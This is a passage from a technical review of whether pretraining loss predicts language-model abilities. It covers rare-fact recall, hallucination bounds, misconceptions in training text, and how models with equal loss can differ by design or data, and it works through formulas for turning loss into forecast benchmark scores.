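Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. Among correctly recalled papers, the median citation count was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. The smallest models mostly produced templates. For example, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different publication years.

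The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on dropout prevention, though their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 80 times the size of the largest dense model in the fit, so they are better treated as a sign of how slowly knowledge of rare topics improves with model size than as forecasts.

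The formula predicts recall from model size and topic frequency, not from loss, so it is only indirect evidence about loss as a proxy. It also covers only one kind of fact, in English, with a single prompt. Scholarly references may be unusually common in training data, and the number of works on a topic is a rough measure of how often the topic appears there. The first author co-founded the company whose service graded the references. The other four authors compared its grades with those of human reviewers and found 94% agreement. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper.

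Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar relationship with a different kind of test. He wrote and collected 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 models with public parameters, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

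Li then asked whether newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size. Accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, a rate he could not distinguish from zero. If factual knowledge had kept pace with small models' improvement on general benchmarks, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. If the methods behind that improvement also lower the loss, a forecaster who relies on loss will overestimate how many more rare facts newer models can recall.

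Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, pose a similar risk. Their total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in their factual accuracy, compared with 41% for the number used per token. Training compute depends mainly on the number used per token, so a forecast based on compute alone omits the better predictor, the total number.

Li's selection of questions probably made the trend look cleaner than it is. He dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, so the remaining questions favor larger models. Li is the article's only author and works at a company.

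### Why a well-trained base model still makes facts up

Some factual errors come from the goal of pretraining rather than from limited storage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this argument about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They start from the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random errors. A simple classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

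error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. For birthdays, V/E is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Pretraining tends to make δ small because miscalibration raises the loss. A calibrated model that cannot distinguish a person's real birthday from a wrong one must therefore state wrong birthdays fairly often.

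The same holds for any fact that follows no pattern. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, s, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, there are 100 million training examples and the model is perfectly calibrated. The two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the square-root term is 0.90, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

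The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often the next question will be about something missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the training examples concern birthdays that appear once, then roughly 20% of new examples will concern birthdays that never appeared. A calibrated model still gives dates for those people, because the text it imitates gives dates, but it can only guess which ones. This does not imply that models cannot remember a fact they have seen once.

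*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of this argument. *Innovation* (2026) separates two of that paper's claims: that some hallucination is unavoidable, and that the hallucination rate is close to the share of facts missing from the training data. It also notes that one form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative when the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

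Under these assumptions, training longer on the same text cannot remove the errors, even if it brings the loss as low as the data allow. More text helps with the facts it repeats, but it also introduces new people and events that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues assume that the answers are random and independent, and that there is only one way to state each fact. Real facts are partly guessable, which loosens the bound, while errors in the training text can add to the model's errors.

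The argument applies only to base models. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Developers can train a model to abstain after pretraining, and its hallucination rate then no longer has to follow from how well it predicts text.

### When the training text is wrong

Real training text, unlike the accurate text assumed so far, repeats popular misconceptions, and a model that predicts it well will repeat them too. This is because the loss measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is right. Suppose 70% of web pages complete a certain sentence with a misconception and 30% with the truth. A model that gives each completion a probability of 0.50 has an average loss of 0.69 nats at that point. If it learns the real proportions, its loss falls to 0.61 nats, but it becomes more likely to repeat the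 misconception. A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.70 would have a higher loss, 0.95 nats.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. At the time, larger models tended to answer less truthfully than smaller ones, even though they predicted text better. That result is now mainly historical, because developers have since become much better at post-training, an improvement that pretraining loss cannot measure. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors of this kind, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

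Base models may also learn where misconceptions tend to appear. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models learned to favor text with a marker of useful knowledge without being told what the marker meant. A model could similarly learn that an encyclopedia and a forum complete the same sentence differently. Its answer would then depend on what the prompt resembles, which would lower the loss without making the model truthful in every setting.

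### What likelihoods reveal about facts

Likelihoods still contain a good deal of information about what is true. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Truth in Contrast* with 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In English, the true statement had the higher likelihood in 72.5% of random true-false pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The average across the eight languages was 64.4%.

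A statement's plain likelihood also depends on its length and how common its words are. Srey and colleagues tried to remove such influences by computing the likelihood of the same statement twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones. They used the difference between the two log-likelihoods as their measure of factual evidence, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. This raised the English result to 77.8% and the average to 68.9%. A score based on asking the model directly whether a statement was true did about as well, averaging 69.4%.

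The signal was much weaker in some languages. In Hindi, plain likelihood was right on 55.0% of the pairs and the contrast on 58.1%, and Thai was only slightly better, so an English result can be a poor guide to factual knowledge in another language. The contrast worked better on base models, at 73.6%, than on instruction-tuned models with their usual chat format, at 65.2%. The statements were all short and simple, so longer claims may be harder to judge.

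A model can often recognise a fact before it can produce it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then asked each model either to state the answer or to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. All eight learned to judge answers before they learned to give them. One likely reason is that judging requires choosing between yes and no, while giving an answer requires choosing among a very large number of possible words.

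The training loss could fall steadily while this gap opened, widened and closed. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the original answers but remained better at recognising them. The loss on sentences about the original facts rose as the models stopped stating them, so it tracked recall well but not recognition.

After training on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave only the new answer but still accepted both as correct. Testing only recall would therefore suggest that the update had succeeded, and it would take a recognition test to detect the old belief.

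Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in leading commercial models, using stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor verify facts with little coverage. With more coverage, they could verify a fact but not state it, and with enough coverage they could do both. This supports the idea that recall needs more repetition than recognition, although the researchers could not see how often each fact appeared in the training data.

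The type of question therefore affects how much a model seems to know. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for a specialist field cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The tests cover different facts, so question format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a forecaster who relied only on the multiple-choice scores would have missed the drop.

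Repeated training on the same documents can also lower loss while recall gets worse. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, continued training three instruction-tuned models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages. Perplexity fell steadily, but recall rose and then dropped. In a longer run on the 100 main pages, recall in the smallest model peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while perplexity kept falling before it levelled off. The models learned little about rarely mentioned people and places in any of the runs. This setup is far from ordinary pretraining, because the models had already been through post-training and made repeated passes over a small collection, so the results apply more to updating finished models than to forecasting new ones.

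### Which facts a forecaster can predict from loss

Average recall on a fixed set of questions is the most promising target. A forecaster could train small models on the planned data, plot their recall against their loss, and extend the curve. The large-model results give some reason to expect a regular curve. Smith and colleagues found that size alone explained 79% of the variation in average recall across 16 models, even though their developers had used different data. Loss also falls predictably with size when the data stay the same. That study did not measure loss, however, so the link from loss to recall is still an inference.

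The small models should also have the same design and numerical precision as the planned model, and a similar ratio of training tokens to parameters. The ratio matters because a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more text. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, a model with 20 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion training tokens matches the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. On malaria prevention, the formula from Smith and colleagues predicts a recall score of 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. The real gap is probably narrower, because the formula leaves out the number of training tokens and many facts would appear more often in the smaller model's training, but equal loss doesn't guarantee that the gap disappears.

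Recall of rare facts needs to be measured separately from the overall loss. Lu and Zhang suggest adding facts to part of the training data a known number of times and testing recall of them alongside the loss. Another option is to measure loss only on sentences that state the facts of interest. This narrower loss tracked recall in experiments by Davidson and colleagues. Neither method measures how often a base model hallucinates about facts missing from its training data. The number of facts that appear only once in that data is a better starting point for estimating that rate.

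Forecasters cannot use loss on ordinary text to predict how truthful a model will be about popular misconceptions, because a model with lower loss may repeat them more often. They have to grade the model's answers against the truth, and to predict how a finished product will behave, they have to do this after post-training.

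## Do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

Models with the same loss usually have the same abilities if they learned from the same data and have similar designs. If they learned from different data, their abilities can be quite different. Even with the same data, models of different designs can differ in how many facts they know. Whether abilities match at the same loss is the central test of loss as a proxy, because a formula that uses only loss predicts the same exam score for both models. If both have a loss of 2.0 nats, but one scores 40% and the other 60%, the formula must be wrong about at least one of them.

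In the optimistic view, which Lourie and colleagues call the perplexity-capability correspondence, models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same abilities, even those that are hard to predict. If this is right, a forecaster needs only one conversion curve for each task and training dataset.

Two models with the same pretraining loss may differ in ability, because they can reach that loss with different combinations of size and data. For example, a 20-billion-parameter model can match Chinchilla's loss by training on more text. Under the 2022 constants, limited size adds 0.083 nats to Chinchilla's loss and limited data adds 0.163, while the figures for the smaller model are 0.128 and 0.119. Suppose that limited size adds twice as much loss on the correct answers of some exam as it does on ordinary text, while limited data adds the same amount on both. The reducible loss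 on the exam would then be 2 × 0.083 + 0.163 = 0.33 nats for Chinchilla and 2 × 0.128 + 0.119 = 0.37 for the smaller model. Chinchilla would be better at the exam even though the two pretraining losses are equal. Equal loss therefore implies equal ability on a task only if size and data trade off on that task at the same rate as they do on ordinary text.

### One curve for each dataset

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied how to predict one loss from another. For a single model, they relate the loss on its training data to its task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers of a downstream task. The relationship is a shifted power law:

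task loss ≈ K × (training loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses, the lowest that models trained on this data could reach on the training text and on the task, respectively. K and κ are fitted constants. With invented values of E₁ = 1.8, E₂ = 0.9, K = 1.5 and κ = 1.2, the formula predicts a task loss of 2.4 nats for a model with a training loss of 2.8, and 1.55 for a model with a training loss of 2.3. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters or training tokens, so it predicts the same task loss for every model with the same training loss.

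In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a curve relates the training losses of two models that used the same compute on different datasets. Its predictions remained good at 20 times the compute used to fit it. A developer who has already fitted a scaling law on one dataset can therefore carry it over to a new one after only a few runs. In some settings, the researchers found this more accurate than extrapolating a scaling law fitted to the new dataset alone. But the method works by fitting a conversion between the datasets, so it gives no reason to think that a loss of 2.5 on one means the same as a loss of 2.5 on the other.

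These experiments used one network design and one training recipe, so they could not show whether the curve depended on the data, the design or the recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models still fell on the old curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from public models and the rest from models of up to about 420 million parameters that they trained themselves.

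They compared two very different designs, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a transformer, which has direct access to all the earlier tokens in its context whenever it predicts the next one. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses those tokens into a running summary of fixed size. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) or a version of The Pile (a mixed collection) without its copyrighted parts.

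Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the model's design had only a minor effect, with losses measured in bits per byte so they could be compared across tokenizers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the networks' depth and width, the context length (from 1,024 to about 3,000 tokens), the learning rate and its schedule, and the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. None of these visibly moved the curve. Such choices still affect how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, but they seem to have little effect on what it can do at that loss.

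The table shows some of their larger models, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. ARC-Easy has school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, and MMLU has exam questions from many subjects. The last three columns give the loss on the correct answers, so lower is better.

| Training text | Design | Loss on held-out text of that kind | Average loss on five kinds of text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
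|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| The Pile (part) | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| The Pile (part) | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 |

When trained on the same dataset, Llama and Mamba have the same loss on held-out text and mostly similar losses on the tests. But among the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy is 0.46 lower than Llama's. A slightly smaller Mamba trained on the same text had a pretraining loss of 2.98 and an ARC-Easy loss of 5.42, so the larger Mamba's extra size lowered its ARC-Easy loss by only 0.15, a third of the difference between Mamba and Llama. Llama did slightly better on ARC-Easy with the other two datasets,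 so neither design has a consistent advantage.

Deviations of this size are easy to miss on a graph that runs from early checkpoints to finished models, but they matter more when comparing two models with nearly equal losses. This may also explain why tokenizers made little difference here, while Schaeffer and Koyejo found that small gaps in bits per byte between tokenizers predicted benchmark scores poorly.

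Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured ability as task loss rather than the share of questions a model gets right. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, followed the curve closely even though the model never did better than chance. The experiments therefore support the claim that models with equal pretraining loss have equal task losses, but inferring that they also get equal scores requires a further step.

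One possible exception was a group of public models that fell noticeably off the curve, even though they shared their training data and design with models on it. These models used weight tying, in which a network uses the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that weight tying was the cause but did not test this. They also cite earlier work in which making a network deeper during training, by copying layers from a smaller one, changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

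### Tests with scores instead of losses

Lourie and colleagues rely on these results and largely assume the correspondence between loss and ability, but they did check it when they compared two placements of a transformer's normalization layers. They plotted accuracy against pretraining loss for models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, and both designs followed the same trend.

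The check is weak evidence for forecasting. The largest of these models has 134 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the tests, such as ARC-Easy, had to be easy enough for such models to make progress on them. Most of the abilities that interest forecasters are well beyond a model of that size. The two designs also differ only in where a few layers go. Lourie and colleagues recommend repeating the check in every new study, since running a few tests takes much less compute than pretraining.

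Separate evidence suggests that loss tracks scores in the simplest case, where models differ only in size or in how long they trained. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites three earlier studies in which such models tended to get the same scores once they had the same loss, including *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. This is only a tendency, since Lourie, Hu and Cho also found many tasks where scores did not follow the loss in any simple way.

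### Equal loss, different knowledge

Two models can have the same average loss while being good at predicting different tokens. In the earlier invented example, learning every rare fact lowered the average loss by only 0.03 nats, so a model that knows all those facts but is 0.03 nats worse on everything else has the same loss as a model that knows none of them. Models with the same loss can be relied on to have the same abilities only if training pushes models of every design towards the same mix of strengths.

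Mixture-of-experts models are an exception. They replace the single large block of parameters in each layer of a dense transformer with several blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. This lets a developer add parameters without adding much computation per token.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same text, about 65 billion tokens. Most of the mixture-of-experts models had 8 to 64 experts per layer, and each token used two of them. At equal perplexity on held-out text, the mixture-of-experts models scored higher on five world-knowledge benchmarks, including TriviaQA, but the two designs did about equally well on nine common-sense benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks. For the mathematics benchmarks, the researchers trained a separate set of models on mathematical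 text.

*Mixture of Parrots* also reports that mixture-of-experts models are worse at reasoning than dense models with the same total number of parameters. Dense models of equal size do more computation per token, and they scored higher on common sense and mathematics. Because this comparison matches models by size rather than loss, it doesn't show that models with the same loss differ in reasoning ability. At equal perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models were not worse at reasoning, but they had more knowledge.

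Two artificial tasks help explain why. In one, models memorised a phone book of random names and numbers. How large a phone book a model could memorise depended on its total parameters, including those in experts it used only occasionally. A mixture-of-experts model that used 42 million parameters per token memorised more than a dense model with ten times as many. In the other task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, but making the model wider helped consistently.

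Jelassi and colleagues also prove a version of this for single-layer transformers. The task is to decide whether two points are connected by a path of exactly two steps. If the layer is too narrow for the number of points, no number of experts can make up for it. Extra experts do help with memorising arbitrary labels, because each expert can store a share of them. They explain the results on real text by proposing that a model can lower its loss either by memorising or by learning to reason better, and that its design influences which it does more of.

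This is compatible with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that design hardly matters, because they did not study mixture-of-experts models or use open-ended trivia questions, where the difference appeared. Seven of their nine tests are among the nine that Jelassi and colleagues count as common sense, and on tests of that kind both groups found that design made little difference at equal loss. Li found that total parameters predict factual accuracy better than the number used per token, which is consistent with the difference on trivia. A forecaster who fits a curve for trivia scores to dense models should therefore expect it to underpredict the scores of mixture-of-experts models with the same loss.

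### Deep models and wide models

The proportions of a dense network may matter too. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026), researchers at ByteDance compared two models with about 3 billion parameters, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 256 transformer blocks and was narrow, and the other had 64 blocks and was twice as wide. (The paper counts the two halves of each block separately, so some of its figures are twice as high.)

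The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but the two models had nearly the same average score over 14 benchmarks, 52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one. The deep model did better on GSM8K (38.1 to 35.3) and MMLU (52.9 to 51.5). The wide model did better on several common-sense tests, including HellaSwag (65.9 to 64.9).

Chen and Wei have weak evidence for their suggestion that depth helps with complex reasoning. The gap between the two models on GSM8K was 2.8 points, but with 1,319 test problems and scores around 37%, the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points. The models also used different learning rates, and each appears to have been trained once. The safer conclusion is only that the wide model's lower loss did not give it a higher average score.

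They found a second mismatch between their new design, Keel, and a standard transformer of the same depth. At a low learning rate, the standard model had a slightly lower training loss than Keel but also a lower benchmark average, 49.5 compared with 50.5. Keel differs from the standard model mainly in where it places normalization and how strongly each layer's input carries through to its output. In the much smaller models of Lourie and colleagues, the placement of normalization had made no visible difference at equal loss. A one-point difference in average score is too small to settle whether loss tracks benchmark performance less closely in larger or deeper models, but it shows why a check at 134 million parameters may not be enough.

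The ByteDance training data are private and the losses are training losses, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on other text. Chen and Wei also had an interest in the outcome, because their paper argues for very deep networks. But some earlier evidence supports their view. Liu and colleagues, in the 2022 work described next, discuss an earlier result in which a deep, narrow transformer did better than a shallow, wide one at the same pretraining loss.

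### Equal predictions, different internals

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can differ in ability even when they all have the lowest possible loss. Such models all give the true probabilities for any text the source can produce, so their predictions are identical.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so Liu and colleagues generated artificial text from sources whose probabilities they could calculate. The sources were a random grammar, which builds sentences from a tree of rules; a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and produces a word from each; and an existing language model restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. The researchers trained networks to fill in a missing word in each sentence, rather than predict the next token, until the loss was close to its minimum.

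They then measured how useful each network's internal representations were. In a test called a linear probe, researchers freeze the network and train a simple classifier on its internal values. Here the classifier had to recover something about how the sentence had been generated, such as which grammatical symbol stood at a certain point in the tree. The networks differed in three ways:

- **Size.** At nearly the same loss, larger networks did better by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.
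- **Length of training.** Accuracy continued to rise after the loss had stopped falling.
- **Training method.** A network trained normally on text from the grammar had a loss of 3.204 and scored 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on another. Liu and colleagues trained a second network of the same design with an extra objective intended to spoil its usefulness for such tasks. Its loss was almost the same, 3.206, but it scored 83.1% and 42.3%.

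The most extreme case was a lookup table, an imaginary model whose internal representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities for the hidden word at each position. Liu and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the grammar and trained the classifier on them. The table's loss was 3.196, the lowest possible, but the classifier scored only 71.2% and 39.7%. The ordinary network had learned something about sentence structure that a simple classifier could use, and that was harder to extract from the probabilities alone.

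Liu and colleagues attribute the effects of size and longer training to noise in the training process. Each training step uses a small random sample of text. Because the text remains partly unpredictable, the steps keep changing the parameters even at the minimum loss. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this noise gradually moves a network towards "flat" settings, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. In their experiments, flatter networks had more useful representations. A larger network has more possible settings, so training can reach a flatter one.

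Liu and colleagues give a simple example of why flatness might help a network transfer to new tasks. The network sees a string with equal numbers of left and right brackets, one of which is hidden, and must predict the hidden one. It can do this by counting how many more brackets there are of one kind than the other. It can also get every answer right by using many random features, which amounts to memorising the strings. Both solutions have zero loss, but only the first contains a count that is useful for a new task, such as measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string is. For a small one-layer network, Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution transfers to this task.

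The finding by Liu and colleagues is a strong counterexample to the idea that loss determines everything about a model, but it has limited bearing on forecasts about base models. If two models that predict the next token give identical probabilities everywhere, they write the same answers to the same prompts, whatever their internals look like. The differences Liu and colleagues found appear when someone trains the model further or attaches a classifier, so these differences matter more for finished products. Prompts unlike anything in the training text are an exception, because equal loss on that text does not guarantee that the models agree elsewhere.

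Real language models also have losses above the minimum. Estimates of Chinchilla's reducible loss range from 0.16 to 0.25 nats, which leaves ample room for two models with the same average loss to make different predictions. The mixture-of-experts results are therefore the more relevant warning for a forecaster who plans to prompt a base model. They involve ordinary text and show differences in the models' answers.

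### Different training data

The correspondence applies only to models trained on the same data. In the table of Llama and Mamba models, the Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 have the same average loss over five kinds of text, 3.58. But the FineWeb-Edu model has a lower loss on the science questions in ARC-Easy (5.73 against 6.25), and the C4 model has a slightly lower loss on HellaSwag (2.95 against 3.02). The two datasets seem to have made the models better at different things, and the average loss doesn't reflect this difference.

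The gap on MMLU is far larger, 2.24 against 5.33, but it may have little to do with knowledge. In the standard version of the test, the answer is one of four letters, and a model that assigned each letter a 25% probability would have a loss of 1.39 nats. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues scored the letters, both models did worse than that, and the gap mostly reflects how familiar each model was with the format of multiple-choice exams. Even so, no one could have predicted this difference in task loss from the average pretraining loss.

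To compare models trained on different data, a researcher has to choose a common text for measuring loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho show that this choice can decide which dataset looks better. They reused results from an earlier study of models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, a mixture that includes web pages, books and computer code. They plotted the models' scores against loss on held-out C4 text, and then against loss on code in 100 programming languages.

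| Test | At equal loss on C4 text | At equal loss on program code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two datasets look the same | C4 looks better |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, asked as a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns show the same models with the same scores, but the text used to measure loss is different. Whichever text a researcher uses, the graph seems to show how much ability each dataset produces at a given loss, but on CoQA the two graphs lead to opposite conclusions.

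The likely reason is that a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models answer the same share of CoQA questions correctly. The one trained on C4 has a loss of 2.8 on C4 text and 2.4 on code. The one trained on RedPajama has a loss of 3.0 on C4 text and 1.6 on code. Comparing them at an equal loss of 3.0 on C4 text means replacing the C4 model with an earlier, weaker checkpoint, which makes RedPajama look better on CoQA. Comparing them at an equal loss of 2.4 on code means replacing the RedPajama model with an earlier, weaker checkpoint, which makes C4 look better.

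Using validation text that resembles the task only partly solves the problem. It avoids judging conversational ability by loss on program code, but the choice of text can still favour some models. C4, for example, is ordinary web text and a reasonable choice for CoQA, but it favours models trained on C4. A forecaster comparing developers who use different private data has no neutral text to use, and would do better to fit a separate curve for each dataset or measure task scores directly.

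Changing the data partway through training can also make loss a poor guide to capability. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a new design trained in two stages and compares it with OLMo-3-7B, an open model. In the first stage, benchmark scores rose as the loss fell. In the second stage, lower final training losses went with worse benchmark scores. The report attributes this to a mismatch between the second-stage data and the tasks, but does not test this explanation. Developers commonly change the data mixture late in pretraining, so a curve fitted on the first stage may not apply after the change.

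### Where the correspondence holds

How reliably equal loss indicates equal ability depends on what differs between the models. The ratings in this table are based on the evidence above and the earlier results on repeated data and numerical precision.

| Difference between the models | Support for equal abilities at equal loss | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters or training tokens, in dense models of ordinary proportions | Good | Recall of rare facts may still differ |
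| Learning rate, schedule or context length, within the usual ranges | Good | Most of the controlled tests used small models, and long-document abilities can differ |
| Tokenizer, with loss in bits per byte | Fairly good | Small gaps in loss mean little |
| Transformer or Mamba, and the placement of normalization | Fairly good for common sense | Little evidence from large models or hard tasks |
| Dense or mixture-of-experts | Fairly good for reasoning, poor for factual knowledge | Mixture-of-experts models know more at equal loss |
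| Very deep or very wide | Uncertain | The main recent evidence is a single company's report |
| Numerical precision | Poor for rare facts | Tested only in small models |
| Many passes over the same text | Poor | Loss can rise while scores improve |
| Training data | Poor | The result can depend on the text used to measure loss |

"Good support" in the table means that two models with the same loss should get similar scores. The scores may still not improve smoothly as the loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho found smooth improvement for only 39% of the tasks they examined.

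To test whether equal loss means equal ability on a particular task, a forecaster can train a small model for a long time and a larger one for a short time, on the same data, until their losses match. If their scores on the task differ by more than the scores from repeated runs of one model, loss alone is not enough to predict performance on that task, and the forecast also needs to include model size. The same test can be used to compare two model designs. It can't show that models with equal loss will still score alike at a hundred times the compute, but a failure at small scale is a good reason not to assume they will.

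## How is a loss turned into a predicted benchmark score?

A forecaster fits a curve to the known losses and benchmark scores of existing models, uses a scaling law to predict the new model's loss, and finds the score on the curve at that loss. The existing models should be trained on the same data as the new one, because the curve depends on the training data. The methods differ mainly in which loss they use and how many curves they fit. Some recent methods add information that the average loss leaves out, and others don't use the loss at all.

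### From general loss to an average error rate

The simplest method needs one curve. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed

error rate = ε − k × exp(−γ × L)

L is the loss on held-out web text, and the error rate is the share of wrong answers, averaged over many tasks. ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, while k and γ determine how quickly the error rate falls as the loss decreases. With invented values of ε = 0.85, k = 2.5 and γ = 0.7, a loss of 3.0 nats gives an error rate of 54%, and a loss of 2.5 gives 42%.

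A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a model must write an n-token answer exactly, and gives each correct token a probability of exp(−L). It gets the whole answer right with probability exp(−n × L), so its error rate is 1 − exp(−n × L), which is the formula with ε = k = 1 and γ = n. For a five-token answer, lowering the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 nats raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%. Most benchmarks don't work this way, so Gadre and colleagues fit all three constants to data.

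"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" trained 104 models on three datasets. For each dataset, it fitted a curve relating loss to average error rate, using six models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. It then forecast the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks. The forecast for the model trained on RedPajama missed by 0.05% of the true error rate. That accuracy was probably partly luck, because the forecasts for the other two datasets missed by 0.14% and 2.94%, and the forecast for a smaller RedPajama model trained on far more text missed by 3.6%.

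Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, they were off by 26% to 82% of the true error rate, depending on the training data. If the true error rate were 30%, a miss of 82% would put the forecast near 55% or 5%. The average across tasks can still be accurate because forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low. It also helped that Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had beaten chance by 10 percentage points.

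Converting loss to error rate took more compute than forecasting the loss. Runs totaling one three-hundredth of the target model's compute were enough to predict its loss to within 0.7%, while fitting the conversion curve took about a twentieth of the target's compute. The curve depended heavily on the largest model used to fit it, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Without that model, the prediction error on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

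### Adding a task loss in the middle

To forecast a single benchmark, researchers usually fit two curves. One predicts the task loss, which is the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, and the other converts the task loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this pair:

task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(−k × (task loss − L₀)))

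The first formula has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but it has new constants for each benchmark. The second is a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve used for factual recall, and accuracy changes fastest at L₀. In these fits a is negative, so accuracy rises as the loss falls.

For MMLU, their published constants are A = 38.07, α = 0.23, B = 100.09, β = 0.24 and E = 0.45, with the loss in bits per byte. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.21 and the data term is 0.09, so the predicted task loss is 0.75. The sigmoid for MMLU has a = −0.74, b = 1.00, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62:

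accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + exp(−4.83 × (task loss − 0.62)))

The forecast for this model is 51.5%, and its actual score was about 49%. The forecast from the unrounded constants was within 0.6 points of the actual score, so rounding the exponents to two decimals moved the forecast by roughly 2 points.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted these curves to a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each size had four training lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The ladder took about 3% of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter target model. With a smaller ladder that used 0.1% of the target's compute, the prediction error on MMLU rose from 1.3% of the score to about 12%.

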